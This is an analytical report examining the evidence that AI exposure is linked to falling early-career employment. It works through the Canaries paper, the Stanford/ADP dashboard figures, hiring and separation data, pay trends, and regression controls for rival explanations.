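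Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. In the main text of their paper, they describe measures based on required education, work experience and training. In the appendix, they describe a different procedure, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rated each title from 1 to 10 for each kind of knowledge, in separate requests. The researchers then averaged the ratings within each occupation. They classed an occupation as high on a scale if its average was above the average for workers in the sample and low otherwise, so an occupation can be high on both scales.

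Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of older workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores. Both results fit the theory, but only the tacit result remains statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of college graduates in an occupation.

The loss of significance is unsurprising because codified knowledge is close to what colleges teach. If AI replaces that knowledge, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. But if graduates' job prospects worsened for some other reason, the control correctly removes a misleading correlation. The scores can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, so the theory's claim about tacit knowledge has better support than its claim about entry-level workers.

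The ratings also depend on how the researchers explained the distinction to the model. In their instructions, they classed programming and mathematics as codified, and customer service and negotiation as tacit. Yet young customer service representatives are one of the paper's main examples of falling employment. They could still fit the theory if their work mostly follows scripts, but then the broad category would describe their jobs poorly.

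### Older ratings, a single platform and missing demand

The β ratings date from 2023, when raters had to imagine a model that worked only with text, accepted at most 2,000 words at a time and had no facts from the past year except those in its input. Summarizing a longer document or looking up recent facts on the internet therefore counted as E2, the category for tasks that would need future software. Current chatbots do both as standard, so half a point for these tasks now looks too low.

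This matters less for a ranking than for a forecast. If AI has improved at most kinds of office work, accountants will still rank above dishwashers. The order would change if AI improved much more at some exposed tasks than at others, or became useful for physical work. Progress has probably been uneven in software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI's score on programming benchmarks from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. One advantage of keeping the old ratings is that nobody could have adjusted them to fit later employment figures.

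The Anthropic data are more current, but they cover only one company's users, as Handa, Troy and colleagues warn. If programmers favor Claude and office clerks favor another chatbot, the index will overstate the difference in AI use between the two occupations. The later releases help show whether the pattern is stable over time, but they cannot correct this bias because they come from the same company.

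The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes a third limitation, which is that neither measure accounts for how demand responds when AI lowers prices. Suppose 100 people at a design firm produce 1,000 websites a year, and AI halves the labor each site needs. If orders stay the same, the firm needs only 50 people. If lower prices raise orders to 1,500, it needs 75, and if orders reach 2,500, it needs 125. The firm's exposure to AI is the same in all three cases. A high score therefore means that the labor needed per unit of output could change, but it doesn't show whether employment will fall.

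### Other measures of exposure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their main comparison with five other measures to see how much the result depended on β. The oldest, from 2018, rates how suitable an occupation's tasks are for machine learning. Three are versions of AI Occupational Exposure, one general, one for language models and one for image generation. They link advances in AI to the human abilities each occupation requires. The fifth is based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so it provides a partial check on the Claude data.

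With every one of these measures, early-career employment fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed quintile between November 2022 and June 2026 (12 percent with β) and grew in the least exposed quintiles. The measures overlap only partly. Eloundou and colleagues found that several earlier scores and occupational salaries together left 28 to 40 percent of the variation in their own scores unexplained.

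The agreement among the five measures makes it unlikely that the finding comes from a quirk in GPT-4's labels. It is weaker evidence that generative AI is responsible, because all five may reflect a broad difference between office work and manual work. The 2018 measure, which predates ChatGPT by four years, produces much the same result. A slump in office hiring for some other reason could also appear in all five.

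The lab plans to explore further measures, including OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework, which Alex Martin Richmond set out in a 2026 report on AI's near-term impact on jobs. As of its October 2026 update, the dashboard still relied on β and the Anthropic data. Both have close ties to companies that sell AI. Three of the four people who created β worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic produces its own index. Adding the OpenAI framework would give the lab another way to rank occupations but would not reduce this dependence on AI developers.

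## The monthly dashboard of entry-level employment

To build the Canaries Dashboard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts the workers in the payroll sample by age and exposure quintile. It turns the counts into an employment index for each group and charts the results for all workers, each age group, four individual occupations, and women and men separately. The lab and ADP describe these charts using several kinds of percentage that are easy to confuse.

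### How the index follows a group

The Canaries paper uses six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. Combined with the five exposure quintiles, they make 30 groups, each with its own employment index that starts at 100 in November 2022.

The groups are defined by age, so their members change as workers get older. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026 and was counted in the 26–30 group. By then, almost everyone in the original early-career group had grown too old for it. The early-career index therefore compares the young workers of late 2022 with the mostly different young workers of June 2026.

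The index can therefore fall even if employers dismiss no one. If employers stopped hiring and nobody left, the 22–25 group would be empty within four years, because all its members would have turned 26. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the actual decline came mainly from reduced hiring.

The lab does not mention seasonal adjustment in its notes. A June figure measured against a November baseline may therefore include ordinary seasonal differences, such as graduates starting work in early summer. Comparing June with the previous June largely avoids this problem.

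### Small differences overall, larger ones among the young

The chart for all workers shows that employment has grown in every exposure quintile since November 2022. In its launch note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported growth of 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed quintile and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed, a difference it called modest.

A second chart lets the reader choose an age group. Among early-career workers, employment has clearly declined in the two most exposed quintiles and grown in the other three. At launch, it was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed quintile and growing by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34 and none among older workers.

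Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the quintiles into two groups to make the role of age easier to see. In the three least exposed quintiles, employment in each age group grew by 5 to 16 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, with no clear order by age, so young workers did about as well as older ones. In the two most exposed quintiles, employment grew by about 10 percent among workers aged 35 to 49 but fell by about 11 percent among those aged 22 to 25. The researchers found a similar divergence by exposure among workers aged 18 to 21, although that group is smaller and its figures fluctuate more.

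The pattern does not hold for every occupation. Early-career employment rose in about 30 percent of the occupations in the most exposed quintile, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed. A quintile's index is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of any one occupation in it.

A third chart shows each age group as a whole, regardless of exposure. In the paper's sample, employment of early-career workers was about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Employment rose in every older group, with the largest increase, 11 percent, among workers aged 35 to 40.

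### Annual, cumulative and year-over-year changes

The launch figures are average annual rates. To find the total change since November 2022, one has to compound them:

cumulative change = (1 + annual rate)^years − 1

The launch data ended in April 2026, 41 months (about 3.42 years) after the starting point. For early-career workers in the most exposed quintile, the cumulative change is 0.962^3.42 − 1, a fall of about 12.4 percent. The table shows the same calculation for all four launch readings.

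| Group | Annual rate since November 2022 | Implied index in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, most exposed quintile | −3.8% | 87.6 |
| Ages 22–25, least exposed quintile | +2.0% | 107.0 |
| All ages, most exposed quintile | +1.1% | 103.8 |
| All ages, least exposed quintile | +2.0% | 107.0 |

Among early-career workers, a difference of 5.8 percentage points a year had added up to a gap of about 19 index points, compared with about 3 points across all ages.

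Year-over-year changes compare a month with the same month one year earlier, so they leave out earlier changes. Suppose a group's index stays at 100 for the first year and then falls by 4 percent in each of the next two years, ending at 92.2. The latest year-over-year change is −4 percent, the average annual change over the three years is −2.7 percent, and the cumulative change is −7.8 percent.

The opening chart in the lab's launch note shows year-over-year changes, while the results section gives average annual rates since November 2022. Readers who compare the two may see an acceleration or slowdown that did not happen.

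### The releases since June 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated the dashboard on 22 July 2026, and ADP Research began publishing a monthly summary the same day. ADP's summaries use year-over-year changes. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the most exposed occupations and the second for the least exposed.

| Release | Data month | Measure | All ages | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 |
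|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | April 2026 | Annual rate since November 2022 | +1.1% / +2.0% | −3.8% / +2.0% | No figure |
| 22 July 2026 | June 2026 | Year over year | −0.2% / +0.6% | −4.3% / flat | −2.6% / +0.9% |
| By 19 August 2026 | July 2026 | Year over year | +0.1% / +1.1% | −3.0% / flat | −2.1% / +1.8% |
| 21 October 2026 | No month given | Charts, with figures in the text only for gender | No figure | No figure | No figure |

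ADP does not define "high exposure" occupations. The term probably refers to the most exposed quintile, because ADP's June figure for early-career workers fits the dashboard's separate figures for women and men in that quintile.

The first row cannot be compared directly with the next two. April's −3.8 percent is an average over more than three years, while July's −3.0 percent covers only the latest year, so the difference between them does not show that the decline was easing.

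The June and July figures use the same measure, and the fall among exposed early-career workers shrank from 4.3 to 3 percent. This means that employment in the group changed by about 1.4 percentage points more favorably between June and July 2026 than between the same months of 2025. A larger or later summer intake of graduates could explain the difference, as could the lab's monthly changes to the set of firms. One month's change is not enough to show that the decline is slowing.

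ADP runs the dashboard with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In its summary of the July data, ADP counts 34 straight months of contraction for exposed early-career workers, starting in October 2023. Employment in each of those months was lower than a year earlier, though it may have risen from one month to the next. The year-over-year figure can also stay negative after employment stops falling. If employment fell until January and then held steady, for example, the figure would stay negative through December.

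The headlines of ADP's summaries make the results for all ages look less stable than they are. ADP reported that employment in AI-exposed occupations "contracted in June" and then that it "rose slightly in July", but the figures, −0.2 and +0.1 percent, differ by only 0.3 points. Both are compatible with the lab's finding that employment has grown in all exposure groups since November 2022, because nearly all the growth in the most exposed occupations came before mid-2025.

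Employment growth has also stalled for young workers in the least exposed occupations. It averaged 2 percent a year between November 2022 and April 2026, but employment was flat over the year to June and again over the year to July. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers has continued to widen because employment in the exposed occupations is still falling. The slowdown in the least exposed occupations suggests that young people's job prospects have worsened more generally, for reasons that AI exposure does not capture.

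In July, the year-over-year difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 3.9 points for workers aged 26 to 30, compared with about 3 points for early-career workers. This may be because the smaller groups of young workers that firms hired into exposed occupations after 2022 are now reaching the older age group. Someone who was 23 in 2023, for example, turned 26 in 2026. If this is the main cause, the decline would spread to older age groups even if AI had no direct effect on more experienced workers.

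### The kept-pace shortfall

For the August 2026 revision of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose a single headline figure. They say that early-career employment in highly exposed occupations is about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of similarly aged workers in less exposed occupations. They calculate this kept-pace shortfall from two indices, one for the two most exposed quintiles together and one for the other three:

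kept-pace shortfall = 1 − (more exposed index ÷ less exposed index)

Between November 2022 and June 2026, early-career employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed group and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed group. The ratio of the two groups' employment, each measured relative to its November 2022 level, is 0.89 ÷ 1.10, or 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent for the more exposed group.

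If exposed occupations started with 1,000 young workers, they would have 890 by June 2026. They would have 1,100 if that number had grown like that of their less exposed peers. The difference of 210 workers is 19 percent of 1,100 and 21 percent of the original 1,000, which is why the authors also describe the result as a divergence of 21 percentage points.

Only 110 of the 210 "missing" workers reflect an actual fall in employment. The other 100 are workers that exposed occupations would have added if they had grown as fast as the comparison group. Almost half of the shortfall therefore depends on assuming that young accountants and programmers would otherwise have gained jobs as quickly as young nurses, cooks and warehouse workers.

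This descriptive measure is simpler than a regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it "requires no modeling choices", but it does involve choosing the starting month, the comparison group, and where to divide the quintiles. The launch readings, which compare only the top and bottom quintiles, imply a shortfall of 18 percent in April 2026 (1 − 87.6 ÷ 107.0). The close agreement suggests that the division between quintiles matters little here.

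In data through July 2025, the authors' measure was 15 percent. The ratio between the two indices therefore fell from 0.85 to 0.81 in 11 months, a drop of nearly 5 percent. This is close to the year-over-year difference of 4.3 points that ADP reported in June between the most and least exposed early-career workers, and it roughly matches the average pace before July 2025, when the ratio fell by about 6 percent a year. Given the rounding, these figures support the authors' statement that the gap has widened steadily, but do not show it widening faster.

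Earlier versions of the paper led with a relative decline of 13 percent, and then 16 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated both figures with a regression that controlled for shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent figure uses a different measure, so it isn't directly comparable with those two. On that measure, the decline grew from 15 to 19 percent.

### The effect on all young workers

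The two most exposed quintiles held about 57 percent of early-career workers in November 2022, so changes in them greatly affect the whole age group. The table shows the changes for a group of 1,000.

| Early-career workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | −63 |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 430 | 473 | +43 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |

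The fall in the exposed occupations took about 6 percentage points off early-career employment (0.57 × 11 percent). Employment growth elsewhere added about 4 points (0.43 × 10 percent). The net decline is about 2 percent, in line with the 1.9 percent Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

If employment in the exposed occupations had held steady, early-career employment would have grown by about 4 percent, still more slowly than employment in the 35–40 group. The authors conclude that the decline in exposed occupations is behind the weak employment of young workers overall, and that the move toward less exposed occupations has not fully offset that decline.

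The effect on the whole workforce is much smaller. Early-career workers made up 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample, or about 340,000 of its 4.6 million workers. If 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed quintiles, an 11 percent fall in that group would be about 21,000 workers, less than half a percent of the sample.

### Four occupations

The dashboard also has charts for four individual occupations, broken down by age. The table gives the findings as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes them on the page it updated on 21 October 2026.

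| Occupation | Exposure | Ages 22–25 | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Most exposed quintile | Large decline | Modest declines in the next-youngest groups, growth in the rest |
| Customer service representatives | Most exposed quintile | Noticeable decline | Decline at ages 26–30, growth in the rest |
| Stock clerks | Second least exposed quintile | Little relationship between age and employment | Little relationship between age and employment |
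| Home health aides | Two least exposed quintiles | Larger gains than in any other age group | Smaller gains than at ages 22–25 |

These charts have an advantage over the comparison between quintiles because they compare workers in the same occupation. Young and old software developers have the same exposure score and work in the same industry. If companies just needed less software, employment would probably have fallen among older developers too, but it grew in the older age groups.

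The comparison still does not isolate the effect of AI. When a company freezes hiring for any reason, its youngest group shrinks first because that group depends on new hires. Its older groups can hold steady or grow as existing staff age into them. A general slowdown in hiring by software companies could therefore produce a similar chart.

The examples also make the pattern look more consistent than it is. Employment of young workers fell in both of the highly exposed occupations shown, but it rose in about three in ten occupations in the same exposure quintile. A chart for one of the occupations where it rose would give visitors a better idea of the variation.

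The gains among young home health aides show that employers are still hiring young people in some occupations. These gains are weak evidence of what would have happened to young programmers without AI, because an aging population is raising demand for home care.

### Women and men

Young women are more likely than young men to work in AI-exposed occupations. Their employment has also grown more slowly or fallen faster than young men's in both the most and least exposed occupations. The dashboard's gender figures cover only workers with a recorded gender.

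| Workers aged 22–25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed quintile, November 2022 | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share in the second most exposed quintile, November 2022 | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Most exposed quintile, annual rate since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Least exposed quintile, annual rate since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Most exposed quintile, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% |
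| Least exposed quintile, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% |

The past-year figures are probably older than the October update, although the page carries that update's date. The falls for women and men are both larger than the 3 percent fall ADP reported for exposed early-career workers as a whole in the year to July 2026, so the figures are unlikely to cover that year. They fit the 4.3 percent fall in the June data well.

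The Stanford Digital Economy Lab distinguishes two possible reasons for the difference between women and men. Women may be more likely to work in exposed occupations, or they may fare worse than men at the same level of exposure. The lab finds both, but concludes that the differences related to AI come largely from women being more likely to work in exposed occupations.

The rates since November 2022 support this conclusion. The difference between the most and least exposed quintiles is 5.8 points a year for women and 5.2 points for men, so exposure has a similar relationship with employment for both.

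However, a rough calculation suggests that occupational exposure accounts for only about a third of the overall difference in employment growth between young women and men, leaving the rest unexplained. The share of young women working in the two most exposed quintiles is 14.5 percentage points higher than the share of young men. If women's employment had grown at the same rate as men's within each quintile, and the quintiles without published rates resembled the nearest one with a rate, this difference in occupations would have lowered women's annual growth by about 0.75 points. Within the same quintile, women's growth was 1.4 to 2 points a year lower than men's.

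The figures for the past year are harder to attribute to AI. Employment of young women in the least exposed occupations fell by 3.6 percent, while that of young men rose by 1.1 percent. The difference between the most and least exposed quintiles was only 1.8 points among women, compared with 4.2 points among men. The lab says the difference between women and men is slightly larger in more exposed occupations. That is true of the rates since November 2022, but over the past year the difference was 4.7 points in the least exposed quintile and 2.3 points in the most exposed.

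The least exposed quintile probably contains few young women. Employment of all early-career workers in it was flat over the year to June, which is possible only if men greatly outnumber women. Figures for a small group can be erratic, so a single year's fall in young women's employment may not last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that men in this quintile are concentrated in manual labor and women in cleaning and health care. The lab's published figures do not show which of these occupations lost young women.

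### The figures in the press

The press has tended to treat the dashboard and the paper as evidence of what AI has done. The description attached to Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article sums up the original finding as "AI is eating entry-level work". In August, Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) passed on a report from Ars Technica. The report's wording was more cautious in the text, where AI only "seems to be" the cause, than in the headline.

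The researchers have encouraged this reading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the phrase "the AI Employment Gap" in the title of their August summary, although in the text they call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

The 19 percent figure covers only early-career workers in the two most exposed quintiles at the firms in the sample, and it is especially easy to misread as the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. The number of workers in this group fell by 11 percent, and employment of all early-career workers fell by about 2 percent. None of these figures measures dismissals, because a group also shrinks when firms hire fewer people to replace those who leave or turn 26.

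"Entry-level" is also an approximation, because the lab sorts workers by age and does not know whether a job is junior. A 25-year-old with four years' experience counts as an early-career worker, while a 35-year-old who retrains and starts a first programming job does not. If employers now fill junior jobs with older applicants, early-career employment could fall without any change in the number of entry-level jobs.

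## Hiring, departures and pay in the payroll records

An employment index doesn't show whether firms are hiring fewer people or losing more of them. Layoffs hurt people who already have jobs, while a fall in hiring mostly hurts people still looking for their first. A fall in hiring is also harder to see, because nobody records the offers a firm did not make.

The Canaries Dashboard charts headcounts, so the evidence on hiring and departures comes from the August 2026 revision of the Canaries paper, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examine whether employers adjusted pay.

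### Counting hires and separations

The researchers count a hire when a worker is on a firm's payroll in one month but was not there the month before. A separation is the reverse: the worker was there the month before and is now gone. For each combination of age group and exposure quintile, they add up these events over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount at the start:

hiring rate = hires over twelve months ÷ headcount twelve months earlier

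separation rate = separations over twelve months ÷ headcount twelve months earlier

A programmer who moves between two firms in the sample counts as one separation and one hire. Separations include resignations as well as layoffs.

A group's headcount also changes when workers age into or out of it, or move to an occupation in another exposure quintile. The invented example below starts with 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile. Each year, 150 more employees leave the group by turning 26 than enter it by turning 22, and nobody changes occupation.

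| Invented year | Hires (rate) | Separations (rate) | Net loss through aging | Final headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady employment | 450 (45%) | 300 (30%) | 150 | 1,000 |
| Reduced hiring | 350 (35%) | 260 (26%) | 150 | 940 |
| Increased separations | 450 (45%) | 360 (36%) | 150 | 940 |

Headcount falls by 6 percent in both of the last two rows, so the employment index would be the same for both. But when hiring is reduced, fewer people leave their firms than in the steady year.

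### Fewer hires, not more departures

The payroll records look consistent with reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring and separation rates each January at firms with records going back to 2018. Hiring fell sharply during the pandemic, though less in the jobs most exposed to AI, and by 2022 both rates had largely returned to their earlier levels. Since then, both have fallen across age groups and exposure levels.

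Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers had been replacing their young staff with AI, separation rates in the most exposed occupations should have risen, or at least fallen less. Instead, the two groups' hiring rates diverged after 2022.

The researchers separately measured workers' movements across age boundaries and between exposure quintiles. Neither changed meaningfully over the period, so they cannot explain the divergence. Census hiring data also show fewer young people entering AI-exposed jobs.

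A firm that loses fewer people needs to hire fewer replacements. In the invented example, separations drop by 40 and hires by 100. Headcount falls by only 60, because the 40 workers who stayed offset 40 of the missing hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that a firm's hiring and departures may each affect the other.

The separation rate could also hide a rise in layoffs if resignations fell by more. Resignations usually far outnumber layoffs, as the economist Bruce Fallick points out in the Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026).

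Household survey data show whether people who leave a job become unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco's analysis for the Dallas Fed, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, found no increase in moves from employment to unemployment among exposed workers aged 20 to 24. But the rate at which young people entering the labor force went straight into highly exposed jobs had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed jobs held steady. The survey's samples are small, so Atkinson and Yamco averaged the figures over twelve months. Their results support the payroll finding, although unemployment claims in California offer some evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

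### The "low-hire, low-fire" argument

William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) that a general slowdown in hiring could harm young workers even if AI had no effect. They describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which firms keep their staff but hire few people. This protects workers who already have jobs but not young people, who depend on new openings. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with jobs fell by 2.24 percentage points, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 barely changed.

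The timing gives the argument some support. In *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, Berger (2026) dates the start of the hiring decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. He also finds that the labor market has worsened for young people at all levels of education.

Rodgers and Kassens tried to separate the causes in a second article, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). They related young people's employment to five factors, including job openings in general and openings that require AI skills. The fall in general openings explained the largest part of the decline in the share of young people in work, and demand for AI skills accounted for about 45 percent of it.

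Some factors offset others, so these percentages are not shares of a fixed total. For example, unemployment among recent graduates rose by 1.98 points, but in the model fewer openings account for an increase of 2.20 points and demand for AI skills for another 1.68. The contraction of manufacturing accounts for a decrease of 1.60 points, which is hard to believe as a causal effect.

A more basic difficulty is that AI could reduce the number of openings. If a bank stops advertising junior analyst posts because AI now does the work, the model counts this as weak general demand, because its AI measure covers only the skills employers ask for in advertisements. The results therefore show that young people suffer when openings are scarce, but not why openings became scarce.

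A general slowdown could explain the payroll pattern only if it also hurt young workers more in exposed occupations than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. During a hiring freeze, a warehouse still gains 22-year-olds as employees it hired at 19 get older, but an accounting firm that recruits only graduates has almost nobody entering the 22-to-25 age group to replace those who turn 26.

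The researchers reply that the divergence also appears where this difference in starting ages is smaller. In occupations where no more than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment fell in the most exposed quintile and grew in the least exposed. The differences extended to workers up to age 30. They also point to a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21. They conclude that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to replace those who leave or grow older.

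This answers the point about starting ages well. It is less effective against the possibility that office hiring slumped more than other hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, because exposed jobs that seldom require a degree, such as receptionist or bank teller, are office jobs too. Atkinson and Yamco compared the fall in young people's entry into exposed jobs with past business cycles and found that it was not typical, which is some evidence against an ordinary downturn.

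Economists also disagree about whether the business cycle produced the low-hire, low-fire market. Fallick sees it as continuing a decline in job turnover that began by the mid-1990s and perhaps as early as the 1980s. An aging and more educated population may explain about half of that decline. On this view, a stronger economy would not fully restore hiring. Cheremukhin and Rincker question the term "low-fire" in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*. After adjusting for long-term trends, they find that hiring is down and firing is rising.

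The hiring market has begun to recover, so late 2026 may offer a better test of whether a general slump caused the divergence among young workers. *JOLTS Preview (October)* (Berger, 2026) puts hiring 1.7 percent above its level in the second half of 2025 and layoffs 2.3 percent below. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that job openings rose from a low of 4 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October, and that finance and professional services led the October figures. If a slump was the cause, the gap should narrow as these industries recruit again.

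The gap was still widening in the July 2026 data, but July is too early for a fair test. Even in October, when job openings rose, the hiring rate held steady, and openings for experienced bankers do not help new graduates.

### Little change in base pay

When demand for a group of workers falls, employers can hire fewer of them, pay them less, or both. To check for lower pay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined annual base salaries, adjusted for inflation. They found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure quintile.

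Average pay can be misleading when hiring changes. Suppose a firm has five new recruits on $50,000 and five experienced workers on $60,000, for an average of $55,000. If the next year it has only two new recruits and still has five experienced workers, the average rises to about $57,100, though pay for each group is the same. A fall in hiring could therefore hide a fall in pay. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at pay for people who stayed with the same firm and for new hires.

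| Group | Real base pay since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Workers who stayed at the same firm | Slower growth in more exposed jobs, but not only among the young |
| New hires, young workers | No obvious relationship with exposure |
| New hires, older workers | Modestly faster growth in more exposed jobs |

The differences are small compared with the gap of roughly 20 percentage points in young workers' employment. Exposed occupations hired fewer young people, but those they hired started on about the same pay relative to other young recruits as before. Employers may still be offering less to a given candidate, because if they have become more selective, they may now be getting better-qualified recruits for the same salary.

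Software developers are a partial exception. Pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since shrunk. Firms may have cut back mainly on their lower-paid junior developers, which would raise average pay among those who remained.

Base salary also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. These are largest in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed to AI. If a software company halved its share awards or a bank cut its bonuses, the data would show no change. The finding that employers adjusted employment rather than pay therefore applies only to base pay.

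### Two explanations for steady pay

One explanation Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer is that wages are slow to fall. Employers tend to avoid cutting salaries, and the researchers cite evidence that they avoid lowering pay even for new hires. A firm that needs less junior work may therefore keep its usual starting salary and hire fewer people. Inflation could later lower real pay if raises are small. The slower pay growth among workers who stayed in exposed jobs might be an early sign of this, but it is not confined to the young workers whose employment fell.

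The other explanation draws on *Expertise* by Autor and Thompson (2025), who treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise. Each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. When automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment falls. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall.

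Their main example is two clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation | Tasks automated | Employment | Real hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mainly less expert, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Mainly expert, such as checking prices against set limits | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

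Autor and Thompson found the same relationships across 303 occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing expert tasks from some exposed jobs and easier tasks from others, so that the effects on wages cancel out on average.

Davis's analysis of wages in 205 occupations, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, gives this idea some support. It found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022, but the relationship varied with the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners in each occupation. Where there was no gap, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 0.28 percentage points less wage growth. Where the gap was near the top of its range, the same increase was associated with 0.2 points more.

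Davis links this to the theory of codified and tacit knowledge, arguing that codified knowledge is the expert part of a beginner's job but the easier part of an experienced worker's. This argument fits the payroll data on employment by age, but fits Autor and Thompson's model less well. In their model, removing the expert part of a job lowers its wages and opens it to more people. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs instead have lower employment and little change in base pay.

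Another of Autor and Thompson's results is closer to that pattern. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, but their wages did not decline. If AI is simply reducing the amount of junior work, employment could likewise fall without a visible fall in pay. However, their evidence covers nearly four decades, while the payroll data since ChatGPT's release cover less than four years.

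## Testing other explanations with the payroll data

Reduced hiring and steady base pay could have many causes besides AI. Between 2020 and 2023, many offices went partly remote, students missed months of normal schooling, interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies stopped expanding. Any of these could have hurt young office workers more than young manual workers, and the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by adding controls to a regression. Controlling for interest rates barely changes their estimate, while controlling for education halves it.

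### The long-difference regression

A long-difference regression compares two dates and ignores the path between them. For each occupation, the researchers calculate the percentage change in an age group's employment between November 2022 and June 2026. They then relate this change to the occupation's exposure quintile:

employment change = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + error

Each Q equals 1 if the occupation belongs to that quintile and 0 otherwise. The least exposed quintile has no term, so a is its average change, and b₅ is the most exposed quintile's average change minus a. Larger occupations get more weight in these averages. If employment grew by 8 percent in the least exposed quintile and fell by 10 percent in the most exposed, b₅ would be −0.18.

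For workers aged 22 to 25, b₅ is −0.179, or about 18 percentage points less growth. The fourth quintile's coefficient is similar, at −0.145, but the second and third quintiles hardly differ from the first. Exposure therefore seems to matter only above a threshold. For workers aged 26 to 30, b₅ is −0.048 and not statistically significant, and for those aged 35 to 40 it is almost zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat older workers as a placebo group. Their results are useful evidence against a general fall in demand but weaker evidence against a hiring freeze.

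The researchers test a rival explanation by adding a control for it to the regression. For education, they sort occupations into five groups by their share of college graduates, so that the regression compares occupations with similar shares but different AI exposure. If education were the real cause and AI exposure were only correlated with it, b₅ should move toward zero. The table shows b₅ for workers aged 22 to 25, with standard errors in parentheses. The main sample contains firms with records since January 2018, and the second contains firms with records since January 2021.

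| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179\* (0.036) | −0.193\* (0.033) |
| Interest-rate exposure | −0.178\* (0.041) | −0.174\* (0.038) |
| Remote work, from job postings | −0.152\* (0.046) | −0.185\* (0.047) |
| Remote work, from job tasks | −0.173\* (0.040) | −0.171\* (0.037) |
| Share of college graduates | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| Interest rates, postings-based remote work and education | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

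\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

With all three controls, the estimate in the main sample is less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. But the standard error is larger, and the 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.19 to +0.03, includes both zero and the original estimate of −0.179. About 600 occupations are too few to separate characteristics that overlap this much.

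### Technology firms and computer jobs

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could explain falling employment among young programmers even if AI had no effect. A change in US tax law also made developers more expensive. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction of domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) list this change as a possible cause in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, but note that its effect on employment has not been measured.

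Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the regression without computer occupations and then without technology firms, using the sample of firms with records since 2021. The estimated difference shrank from −0.193 to −0.190 without computer occupations and to −0.166 without technology firms, so at least 86% of it remained in each case. The result for the most exposed quintile therefore barely depends on software developers, the best-known example of the decline.

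### Interest rates

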